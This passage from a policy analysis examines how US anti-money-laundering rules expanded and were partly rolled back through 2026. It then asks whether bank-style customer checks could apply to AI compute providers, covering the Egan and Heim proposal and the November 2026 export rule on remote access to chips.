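A government that blames a gap in the rules for poor results should be able to show that dirty money moved into that gap. A rise in suspicious business among money transmitters soon after banks tightened their checks would be evidence of this, especially if the rise was larger where banks tightened more. Finding laundering in an uncovered trade isn't enough, because it may always have been there.

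A proposal to extend the rules should also include a prediction of the extension's effects. If the weakest-link argument is right, closing an important gap makes laundering more expensive. Police could track this through the fees launderers quote to undercover officers. Researchers could also pose as customers and try to open accounts before and after the new duty takes effect. The relevant measure is total laundering across all channels, because a drop in laundering through money transmitters means little if the money has moved into property.

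The government then needs a comparison group, which AMLA's selection process could provide. AMLA will choose about 40 firms for direct supervision, largely by risk, and some similar firms will narrowly miss selection. If test customers with suspicious stories get through as easily at the chosen firms as at the near misses after a few years, central supervision probably isn't improving the checks. Detecting a modest effect would require more firms or several rounds of selection, and the comparison would have to begin before 2028.

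A bad result should lower a believer's confidence in the rules, but it doesn't have to make her abandon them. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rules would work with complete coverage. While coverage still has a gap, she puts the chance of seeing no fall in laundering at 90 percent if the rules would work once the gap closed, and 95 percent if they wouldn't. If she then sees no fall, her confidence should drop only to 49 percent, because that result was likely either way.

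Then she closes the gap. Because crime data are poor, she might still see no improvement even if the design works, but the chance of that is now perhaps 30 percent, compared with 95 percent if it doesn't work. A second disappointing result should cut her confidence in the design to about 23 percent. But if she blames another gap, she can discount the result as she did the first and barely change her mind. Ten disappointing results, each blamed on a new gap, would still leave her 37 percent confident.

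## Testing the pattern against cases where expansion stopped

American AML rules do not always expand. In 1999 bank regulators dropped a plan to make every bank profile its customers. In 2026 the Treasury permanently ended ownership reporting for American companies and abandoned three proposals. But most of what officials dropped was new or had never taken effect, and banks' older duties stayed in place. And in May 2026 the president told the Treasury to prepare new customer checks, partly aimed at people without legal immigration status.

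### The plan that regulators withdrew in 1999

In December 1998 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and two other bank regulators proposed rules called "Know Your Customer". The rules would have required each bank to identify its customers, find out where their money came from, work out which transactions were normal for them, and watch for any that weren't. The FDIC alone received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all of them hostile. The Libertarian Party had organised many of them through a website, and banks objected too. The regulators withdrew the plan in March 1999.

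The main requirements of the regulators' proposal returned in stages. In October 2001, weeks after the September attacks, Congress ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers, and banks had to meet them from October 2003. The requirement concerning customers' normal transactions took longer. Examiners gradually came to expect it, and in 2016 FinCEN included it in the rule that made banks identify the owners of companies. By May 2018, when that rule took effect, banks had to do most of what the regulators had proposed twenty years earlier.

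The later versions drew no protest like the one in 1999. The first of these was part of a long emergency bill, and the second was in a technical rule that mostly concerned companies. Public anger can stop a single proposal with a memorable name, but it is much less effective against a change in what examiners ask for, because few customers hear about it.

### Who wanted an ownership register

The campaign for an American register of company owners relied heavily on criticism from abroad. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) identified serious gaps in the authorities' access to accurate ownership information. In 2020, while the Senate was considering a bill, Clark Gascoigne of the FACT Coalition, an alliance that campaigns for financial transparency, circulated a later FATF finding of similar gaps. He also pointed out that the House had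 already passed a similar bill with the backing of the Trump White House. Trump's second administration later exempted American companies.

Banks were on the same side as the campaigners. The American Bankers Association had long called for a national database and supported two of the bills, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Sanneh (2026) explains in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had been responsible since 2018 for identifying the owners of companies that opened accounts, and hoped a government database would help. The database would also have moved some of the work onto the companies.

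Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. In the next administration, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen welcomed a stricter FATF standard on anonymous companies and called the issue "a priority of the United States at home and abroad" (U.S. Treasury, 2022).

### How the Treasury ended it

Companies began to report on January 1, 2024. The government expected the act to cover about 32 million companies, mostly small ones, because it exempted large operating companies. National Small Business United, a trade association, sued, and in March 2024 a federal court in Alabama ruled the act unconstitutional. Other courts disagreed, and over the following winter a series of rulings suspended and revived the reporting deadline.

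In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all domestic companies from reporting their owners, after it had received about 15 million reports from them. The final rule, in force since August 14, 2026, made the exemption permanent. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name any American owners. An American who owns a company through a foreign entity can therefore stay out of the database.

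The Treasury could do all of this without Congress. The act lets the secretary exempt a class of companies, with the agreement of the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to the authorities. Congress has not repealed the act, so a later secretary could try to end the exemption.

Reviving the register will be harder if FinCEN deletes the old reports. Pycraft describes a plan to remove all information about Americans from the database at once, which needs approval from the National Archives. Public comments closed on November 30, 2026, and there seems to be no decision yet. Many commenters on the interim rule had asked for deletion, and FinCEN agreed that "privacy, information security, and the trust of the public all argue for the removal". If each of the 15 million reports took an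 hour of someone's time at $50 an hour, companies spent $750 million on them, and a government that revived the register would have to ask them to spend it again.

Anti-corruption groups opposed the repeal. Transparency International U.S. and Democracy Defenders Action discussed it in WBUR's *Did the Treasury just make it easier to launder money?* (2026). State law has not filled the gap. Medina (2026) reports in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* that the reforms politicians promised after the 2021 leak of offshore records have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

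The repeal fits poorly with the theory that a few people with much to gain prevail over many who each bear a small burden. Each company had to file only one fairly short form and occasional updates, which people should tolerate under that theory. But small-company owners had to fill in the form themselves, and the act threatened deliberate offenders with daily fines and even prison. Those demands and threats are much easier to notice than a few dollars added to the price of sugar. Trade associations could also sue on behalf of all their members.

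Hardly anyone made a living from the register. Some firms sold help with the form, but companies reported directly to the government, so banks didn't each need a new department and no profession with its own exams developed. Banks lost a tool they had hoped to use, but no income. The register had also operated for less than fifteen months when FinCEN exempted domestic companies. This is as if the legislature in the car inspection example had cancelled the programme before most garages bought their equipment.

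### Enforcement aimed at serious failures

In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for banks' AML programmes, and the Federal Reserve proposed its own version on July 7. Banks would have to put more of their resources into high-risk customers. In return, according to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Reserve would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Financial firms had wanted something like this for years, and in June the securities industry complained that the expectations were still not clear enough.

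The distinction could reduce the defensive reporting that Takáts described. If examiners ignored isolated mistakes but still punished banks that had stopped looking for suspicious activity, as TD Bank had, banks would have less reason to file weak reports and just as much reason to monitor transactions.

This depends on examiners judging errors the way banks expect. Suppose that, out of 7,000 alerts, a bank closed 20 that it should have reported. One examiner might see 20 isolated errors, and another might see a systemic weakness in the bank's staff training. A bank that can't predict which examiner it will get will probably keep filing. None of the agencies appears to have finished its rule, so there is no evidence either way.

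Penalties have also continued. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the American brokerage arm of UBS $125 million, the agency's largest penalty against a securities broker. The firm had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. States also have their own powers, and in July Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information during an inquiry that began with the Panama Papers.

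Other changes have been smaller. In September five federal agencies reminded banks that they may discuss suspicious payments with a customer, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists. This did not change the law, but it may help customers learn why a bank blocked a payment. The Treasury is still only considering a higher threshold for cash reports. Meanwhile, it has kept a much lower one in certain areas near the Mexican border, where money services businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. In September FinCEN renewed this requirement until March 2027, but dropped California and Arizona and limited it to particular postcodes in Texas and New Mexico.

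### Three proposals that never took effect

In autumn 2026 FinCEN also dropped three proposals that would have extended reporting or record-keeping:

- **Cross-border payments.** Banks must collect and pass on identifying information with transfers of $3,000 or more. A 2020 proposal would have lowered this to $250 for payments into or out of the country, and applied it to cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports its withdrawal.
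- **Mixers.** A crypto mixer pools coins from many users and pays out different ones, which makes the coins hard to trace. A 2023 proposal would have made financial firms report transactions that involved foreign mixers.
- **Private wallets.** Some people hold cryptocurrency themselves instead of leaving it with an exchange. Another 2020 proposal would have made banks and exchanges keep records and file reports on larger payments to and from such wallets.

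FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda when it dropped the wallet proposal (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). But party politics can't be the whole explanation, because Trump's first administration had proposed both the wallet rule and the cross-border rule. Crypto companies have since become a much more powerful lobby.

Congress is having a similar argument over the Clarity Act, a bill on crypto markets. *Law enforcement, banks warn of money laundering gaps* (Medina, 2026) describes a lobbying contest between the crypto industry and law enforcement groups, with banks also warning about gaps in the bill. Banks have a commercial reason to want their rivals covered, as Australian financial firms did with lawyers and estate agents. The contest shows where each group stands on crypto rules in general, but it doesn't establish who persuaded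 FinCEN to drop these three proposals.

It is easier for a government to drop a proposal than to repeal a law. Banks had not yet hired staff for these rules, and investigators had not come to rely on the data. The police went without information they might have had, but nobody can say how useful it would have been because nobody collected it.

### The new checks in Executive Order 14406

On May 19, 2026, President Trump signed an order that points the other way. The text, in the Federal Register's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), gives the Treasury three main AML tasks:

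1. Within 60 days, warn financial firms about ways in which people without permission to work, and their employers, might exploit the financial system.
2. Within 90 days, propose stronger rules on customer due diligence.
3. Within 180 days, consider stronger rules on identifying customers, taking account of the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates.

The warning must list signs of payroll tax evasion, shell companies that hide wage payments, and cash withdrawals that match paydays. It must also cover customers without verified immigration status who use an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) to open an account or get credit. The tax service issues ITINs to people who have to file a tax return but can't get a Social Security number. The order allows the Treasury to treat an ITIN as a risk factor that calls for extra checks.

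For the due diligence rules, the order calls for banks to "maintain the authority" to find out whether account holders have legal immigration status and permission to work, where this is relevant to risks such as fraud. It doesn't require them to ask. Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation* reports that the administration had considered making firms verify every customer's citizenship but did not do so. Money Laundering News' *Executive Order Signals Major Shift in Federal Expectations* (2026) still describes the order as a significant shift in what the government expects of banks.

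The order's evidence is mostly about people other than unauthorised workers. It mentions Mexican cartels, fentanyl and Chinese laundering networks that used the accounts of foreign passport holders to move more than $312 billion. That figure appears to be FinCEN's total for suspicious transactions that firms reported, not for proven laundering. None of this evidence shows how much money unauthorised workers launder, or whether checking their immigration status would reveal it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a crackdown on illicit activity that threatens national security, but parts of the order are about lending, on the grounds that a borrower who is deported may not repay.

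FinCEN issued the due diligence proposal in November, about three months after the deadline. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes three changes. The first would make explicit that a bank can ask for more information about a company's owners if doing so may help reduce risk or address "supervisory concerns". The second would make permanent an existing concession that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again each time it opens another account. The third would specify what the bank must find out about each owner.

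The second change plainly reduces the work. The first adds no formal duty, but it could create one in practice. For example, a landscaping company owned by two brothers, one of whom gave the bank an ITIN, might withdraw $4,000 in cash every Friday. If the bank doesn't ask about his status and the company turns out to be paying workers off the books, an examiner can point to the Treasury's warning and ask why it didn't. Asking takes the bank very little effort, and after one or two such conversations with examiners it will probably ask everyone with an ITIN, or refuse them as customers. That would be the kind of regulatory creep Tsingou described.

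The programme proposals could limit this if examiners stop punishing isolated failures. The November proposal concerns the owners of companies, so it doesn't by itself give banks a reason to question someone opening a personal account, although the order's broader language could. If banks start refusing these customers, more wages will move in cash, and the police will see less of the payroll fraud that the order is supposed to uncover.

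The White House wanted this expansion as part of its immigration policy, and there is no sign that the vendors and compliance officers who profit from AML rules asked for it. They can still benefit, since someone has to design the new questions and train staff to ask them.

The Treasury has also kept using its more targeted powers. In *Operation Economic Outcast Severs MEXC Global's Access to the U.S. Financial System*, the department accuses the crypto exchange of handling at least $16 billion in illicit finance, including money for a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Cutting off one foreign exchange doesn't require millions of small companies to file a new form, which probably makes it attractive to a government that wants to look tough while deregulating.

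### What the FATF found in 2026

The FATF adopted its evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and published it on December 1. According to Pycraft's account of the report, the assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable" and rated it high or substantial on nine of the eleven effectiveness outcomes. They gave low ratings for ownership transparency and for the supervision of trades outside finance, the latter because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive AML duties.

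Both sides could cite the FATF's findings on the American system. On November 6 the Treasury announced that the FATF had recognised the system's effectiveness. A month later, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the FATF and two other international bodies had found the country falling short.

On ownership, the assessors objected most to the exemptions. They compared the 11,667 foreign companies a year that FinCEN now expects to report with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. Only the first figure is annual, but even ten years of foreign companies at that rate would be less than 0.4 percent of 32 million. The assessors found that the United States had not shown that the narrower rule still matched the risks. They accepted that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but thought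 that scattered records and slow access kept them from doing so systematically.

The FATF wants federal authorities to be able, within three years, to quickly get accurate and current ownership information on domestic companies and on Americans who own foreign ones. It wants FinCEN to remove the exemption from reporting American owners by the same deadline. The first request leaves some choice of method, so the government might try to meet it partly with banks' records. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that FinCEN was preparing new rules on how banks identify owners even as most companies stopped reporting theirs.

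The ratings are weak evidence of whether the register would have reduced crime. The United States got the same low effectiveness rating for ownership in 2016, before the register existed, and in 2026, after FinCEN had exempted almost everyone from it. Its grade for the law itself changed with the legislation. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised that grade from non-compliant to largely compliant, partly because of the Corporate Transparency Act, according to JD Supra. In 2026 the grade fell to partially compliant. Nobody seems to have published a count of cases that the register helped to solve.

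Supporters of the register had warned that a poor evaluation would be expensive. The FACT Coalition argues in *FACT Sheets* that the FATF's findings can affect investment and access to finance. That threat is serious for a small country but weak for the United States. The country has ten grades below largely compliant and two low effectiveness ratings, fewer than the fifteen weak grades or six low ratings that can move a country towards the FATF's public lists. Foreign banks also can't easily avoid the country that issues the dollar.

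### A broken ratchet, a pause or a new purpose

Judge and Kashyap were right to call the history only "largely" a one-way ratchet, because the ownership register is a clear case of the rules shrinking after they took effect. The other cases are weaker evidence.

| Rule | How far it had got | Who wanted less | Who wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer profiling, 1998 | Proposal, three months old | The public, libertarians, banks | Bank regulators |
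| Company ownership reports | In force for under 15 months | Small-business groups, privacy advocates | Anti-corruption groups, banks, the FATF |
| Enforcement of bank programmes | In force for decades, with a lighter approach proposed | Banks, securities firms, the administration | No clear opponent so far |
| Cross-border, mixer and wallet proposals | Never in force | The administration and, on crypto, probably the industry | Earlier Treasury officials |

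Three conditions seem to have made reversal possible. The rules officials dropped were new or untested, so few jobs depended on them. This fits the idea that a policy creates its own defenders over time, but we would see much the same pattern if officials simply found new rules easier to abandon. The people who paid for the rules also knew they were paying, or belonged to an industry with good lobbyists. Finally, officials could act without a vote in Congress.

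An agency's power to act alone is not enough to make it loosen a rule. The Treasury could have raised the $10,000 threshold for cash reports at any time since 1972, but it hasn't. Banks complain about the reports, but they have already built the systems that produce them, and most customers don't know the reports exist.

A country's international position also mattered. Australia widened its rules before a FATF evaluation because it feared being listed, while the United States narrowed its rules a year before its own evaluation. The EU, which is extending its rules, never had such a change of political direction.

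Evidence about results played almost no part in the repeal. FinCEN defended it by citing burden and privacy, not a study showing that ownership reports don't catch criminals. The US government narrowed the rules the way governments had widened them, without measuring what they achieved. A reversal based on changed priorities is easier to undo than one based on evidence, because the next administration only needs different priorities.

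In 2026, banks' anti-money-laundering duties are changing in purpose more than they are shrinking. Banks may face fewer penalties for minor errors, but they must still identify customers, monitor accounts and file reports. The government now wants to use those duties for immigration enforcement as well, as it once did for drugs and terrorism. Each new purpose is easy to add because the duties are already in place.

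It is too early to tell whether the repeal of the register will last. The withdrawal of 1999 held for two and a half years, until an attack changed the politics. A comparable test would be a major crime or scandal that investigators trace to an anonymous American company. If Congress and the Treasury still left the register closed, that would show that the rule's expansion had stopped rather than paused. The number of reports banks file is a second test, and easier to watch. It was still rising in fiscal 2025, before most of these changes.

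## What customer checks on computing power would require

The United States still seems to have no general rule that sellers of computing power must identify their customers. But since November 19, 2026, its export controls have required chip exporters and foreign data centres to find out whether large customers belong to companies in China or certain other countries. This requirement is narrower than what the early advocates of compute KYC wanted, and it has a different purpose.

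### Why the banking model looked suitable

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Many developers rent these chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed giving these providers duties like a bank's. They argued that the provider controls computing power the developer can't do without. The provider also already has useful records, because it bills customers by the hour for each chip.

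The law also had a gap. The United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

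Egan and Heim did not want to ban Chinese customers altogether, partly because a ban would push them towards other suppliers. They also thought renting gave the United States more control than selling, because a provider can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China.

### A customer's path through Egan and Heim's scheme

A start-up that rents chips from an American cloud provider to train a large language model would face checks only if the provider had enough chips for a very large project and the start-up used enough of them. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also cover companies that train models on their own chips. If it didn't, some of the leading developers would escape the checks.

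The threshold would be a total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider could estimate the start-up's total from its bill:

total operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

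Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If the start-up rents 5,000 of them and achieves 40 percent of that speed, it reaches the threshold after about 117 days. But the provider may not know the 40 percent figure, and if it assumes full speed, it will count the start-up as over the threshold after 47 days.

Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expected few surprises, since customers spending tens of millions of dollars on chips usually negotiate with sales staff first. They noted that experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total computing use to two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training any single model that large.

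Before the start-up crossed it, the provider would have to collect and verify:

- its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members;
- the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners;
- a general description of what it wants the chips for, and details of anyone to whom it will sublet them.

Most companies have already given their bank much of this, so Egan and Heim expected it to be easy to collect. Monitoring what the customer does afterwards is harder. A bank can see who pays its customer and how much, but a cloud provider normally can't see the customer's code or data. It can see how many chips the customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. From this, the provider may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one, since both can take a lot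 of chips.

The provider would report customers to the Commerce Department only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a place on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. A request for far more computing power than today's best models need would also count. This last sign would flag some legitimate companies, but one of the scheme's aims is to warn the government of sudden advances.

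The government could then order the provider to suspend the start-up's access if it had broken the rules.

In 2023 only a handful of models would have reached the threshold. With perhaps 50 reports a year, officials could read them all, so the excess of weak reports that Takáts described would not be a serious problem. But Egan and Heim also expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. Even at the slower rate, a developer that used an eighth of the threshold in 2023 would reach it in 2026.

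The government could raise the threshold to limit how much it covers. But better methods let developers get the same results with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews to weigh both considerations. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972, which suggests Congress should put such reviews into the law.

### Lessons taken from banks

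Egan and Heim's main lesson from banking was that companies may ignore a rule until someone enforces it. Banks filed few of the required cash reports until 1985, when the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply. Egan and Heim therefore recommended substantial penalties for deliberate violations and suggested rewards for employees who report them.

Egan and Heim also expected customers to split their orders, as bank customers split deposits. A developer could buy 40 percent of the threshold amount from each of three providers. None of the orders would trigger even the 50 percent warning, though the total would be 20 percent over the threshold. Splitting makes training less efficient, because training works best when all the chips share one fast network. Providers could catch it by comparing customer lists, using methods that reveal only the names two lists have in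 common. But competitors who share information may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance.

Shell companies would be harder to deal with now than in 2023. Egan and Heim hoped FinCEN's ownership register would help, but it no longer covers domestic companies, so a provider would have to rely more on what the customer told it.

Cost is a weaker objection to customer checks on computing power than to those in banking. Renting 1,000 H200 chips for a year, at an assumed $3 an hour each, costs about $26 million. A thorough $10,000 investigation of the customer would add about 0.04 percent to that bill.

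Egan and Heim draw lessons from banking about enforcement, evasion, cost and international cooperation. They do not ask whether customer checks reduced crime, which is the part of the banking record that should worry a government most. Checks may work better for computing power, because there are far fewer large AI developers than criminals with money to hide, and developers have no easy alternative comparable to cash.

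### Microsoft's version and the 2024 cloud proposal

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed a broader set of duties to know the cloud, the customer and the content. Developers of powerful models would have to know which data centres their models run on, and companies that offer the models would have to know who uses them. Labels or similar marks would let the public recognise AI-made content. Only part of this resembles customer checks in banking, since a label on a fake video, for instance, helps viewers but doesn't identify whoever made it.

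The US government had meanwhile been working on customer checks for a different reason: foreign hackers were renting American servers to carry out attacks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

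The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would apply however little computing power a customer rented, so the cost would depend mainly on the number of accounts. The largest bank in GAO's sample spent roughly $100 per account complying with the rule about company owners. At that rate, checking a million foreign customers would cost a provider $100 million, while checking only 50 customers above Egan and Heim's threshold would cost $5,000. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for everyone and detailed ones for the largest users.

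### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

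The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced controls on remote access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

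Under the rule's main requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign-based companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Theaim is companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

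"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So it takes 758 H200s to cross the threshold. As a rough check, PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so crossing the threshold must take at least 572 of them. Nvidia's newer chips are faster, so a few hundred would be enough.

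This is far fewer chips than the largest AI projects use. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H200s would need a little over two years to train a model the size of GPT-4, or about one year using faster 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold therefore also covers companies that rent chips for ordinary work, such as running a popular chatbot. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

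Data centres can't avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two connected sites. If each site provides 500 H200s, each has 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster says the bureau counts data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and connects the chips itself.

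It is also unclear whether two Chinese customers with 400 chips each at the same site would be counted together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power provided to "companies", which suggests adding the two together, but Wiley refers to power provided to "an entity", which suggests counting them separately. Operators with several small Chinese customers will want the bureau to settle this.

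The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that chips going to American-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and the government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The FATF's lists put similar pressure on governments, though under this rule one country makes the decisions.

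### Checking for a forbidden customer or identifying everyone

The November rule creates customer checks indirectly. In export law, a seller "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly likely to be true, and deliberately not asking is no defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore tells data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The bureau had already used customer checks in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200s to China. Approval depended partly on whether the Chinese buyer would check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

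Suppose a Norwegian data centre operator rents 1,000 H200s to a German carmaker and 1,000 to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Under the November rule, the operator must check both customers, but only the Singapore company triggers a licence requirement. Once the operator has good reason to believe that the carmaker has no parent in a listed country, it does not have to report the carmaker's activities to the US government.

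Under Egan and Heim's scheme, an American provider with the same two customers would identify both once they approached the threshold, even if neither had any link to China. It could serve both, but it would probably have to report the Singapore company because of its Chinese parent. A general duty of this kind helps the government see who is building large models, while under an export rule it receives licence applications from sellers who already know they have a restricted customer.

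The November rule also has a gap that a general duty would cover. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This involves no export because the chips stay in the country.

### How to tell whether the checks work

Each version is meant to prevent something different, so success would look different too.

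| Version | What it is meant to prevent | What would show success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Dangerous advances that take the government by surprise, and use of American chips by hostile militaries | Most large models appear in reports before their developers announce them | Secret projects may never become public |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Misuse of powerful models, and deception with AI-made content | Less harm from models whose providers check users than from similar models without checks | Users can switch to models that anyone can download |
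| Cloud proposal, 2024 | Cyberattacks from American servers rented by foreigners | Fewer attacks traced to those servers, with no matching rise elsewhere | Hackers can use stolen identities or foreign servers |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Chinese and other restricted companies training and running advanced models on American chips abroad | Those companies have less computing power in total | They can rent in the United States, smuggle chips or use Chinese ones |

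Egan and Heim's scheme would be easier to evaluate than AML rules. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, but developers announce most of their large models, and outsiders can often estimate how much computing power went into them. Suppose developers announce 40 models above the threshold in a year, 30 of them trained on rented American chips. If providers had identified the customer for 27 of those 30, the scheme would have found 90 percent of the known projects it was supposed to cover. That figure wouldn't show that the government had prevented any harm, but it would be a better measure of coverage than any available for banks.

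The early evidence on the November rule is mostly about markets. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips have fallen in Asia and that data centres there are looking for American customers. This fits a loss of Chinese customers, but prices can fall for other reasons, such as a larger supply of chips. A bigger drop in Asia than in the United States would be stronger evidence. Even that would not show that the Chinese companies had less computing power, because they might have found it elsewhere.

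Trade figures can help detect smuggling but not renting, which moves no goods across a border. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The gap also includes ordinary servers, but high prices per unit suggest that many of the shipments contain AI chips. If the gap narrowed after November 2026, particularly for expensive equipment sent through Malaysia and Indonesia, the new licence requirement for those countries might be working.

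Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and they rely partly on private sources. A group of 758 H200s draws roughly one megawatt, so if the estimate is right, more than a thousand times the threshold amount is already in China, where customer checks at foreign data centres can't cover it.

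## Judging whether compute checks would attract the same supporters

Most of the groups that press for wider AML rules already have counterparts in the debate over AI chips. Security companies, members of Congress and advocacy groups want more monitoring, and some of those companies would probably profit from it. But no profession depends on the checks yet, and the companies that would pay for them are few, rich and well aware of the cost.

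Much of the evidence comes from the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would make exporters verify where advanced AI chips are. The bill is not compute KYC, because it would not identify who rents the chips, but it supports the same export controls as the November 2026 rule on remote access, and the lobbying around it is easier to observe.

### The two systems side by side

| Feature | AML rules | Checks on computing power |
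|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Thousands of American banks and about 280,000 other firms | A small number of large providers under Egan and Heim's scheme; chip exporters and large foreign data centres under the export rule; every American cloud provider with foreign customers under the 2024 proposal |
| Who bears the cost | Banks first, then customers who mostly don't know it | Chip makers, cloud firms and large AI developers, who do know it |
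| Whether results can be measured | Costs and activity, but not the crime prevented | The share of known large projects identified and, roughly, the computing power restricted companies have, but not the disasters prevented |
| Penalty for a missed case | Billions of dollars for the worst failures | Fines of up to twice the value of a sale, and loss of the right to export |
| Secrecy of the data | Individual reports are confidential, but governments publish totals | Licence applications are confidential, and some evidence of smuggling is probably classified |
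| Uncovered channels | Cash, hawalas and, in the United States, lawyers and estate agents | Smuggled chips, Chinese chips, and chips rented inside the United States |

Whether a compliance profession develops probably depends most on how many firms the rules cover. Fifty providers with five compliance staff each would employ 250 people, about 2 percent of the number who did AML work at 19 large American banks. That is too few to support a large certifying body. The 2024 proposal could support one, because it would apply to every provider that rents any amount of computing power to foreigners.

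The penalties could also work differently. A bank protects itself by filing a report, while a chip seller under the export rule protects itself by refusing the customer. It will refuse if

chance that the customer is restricted × chance of discovery × fine > profit on the sale

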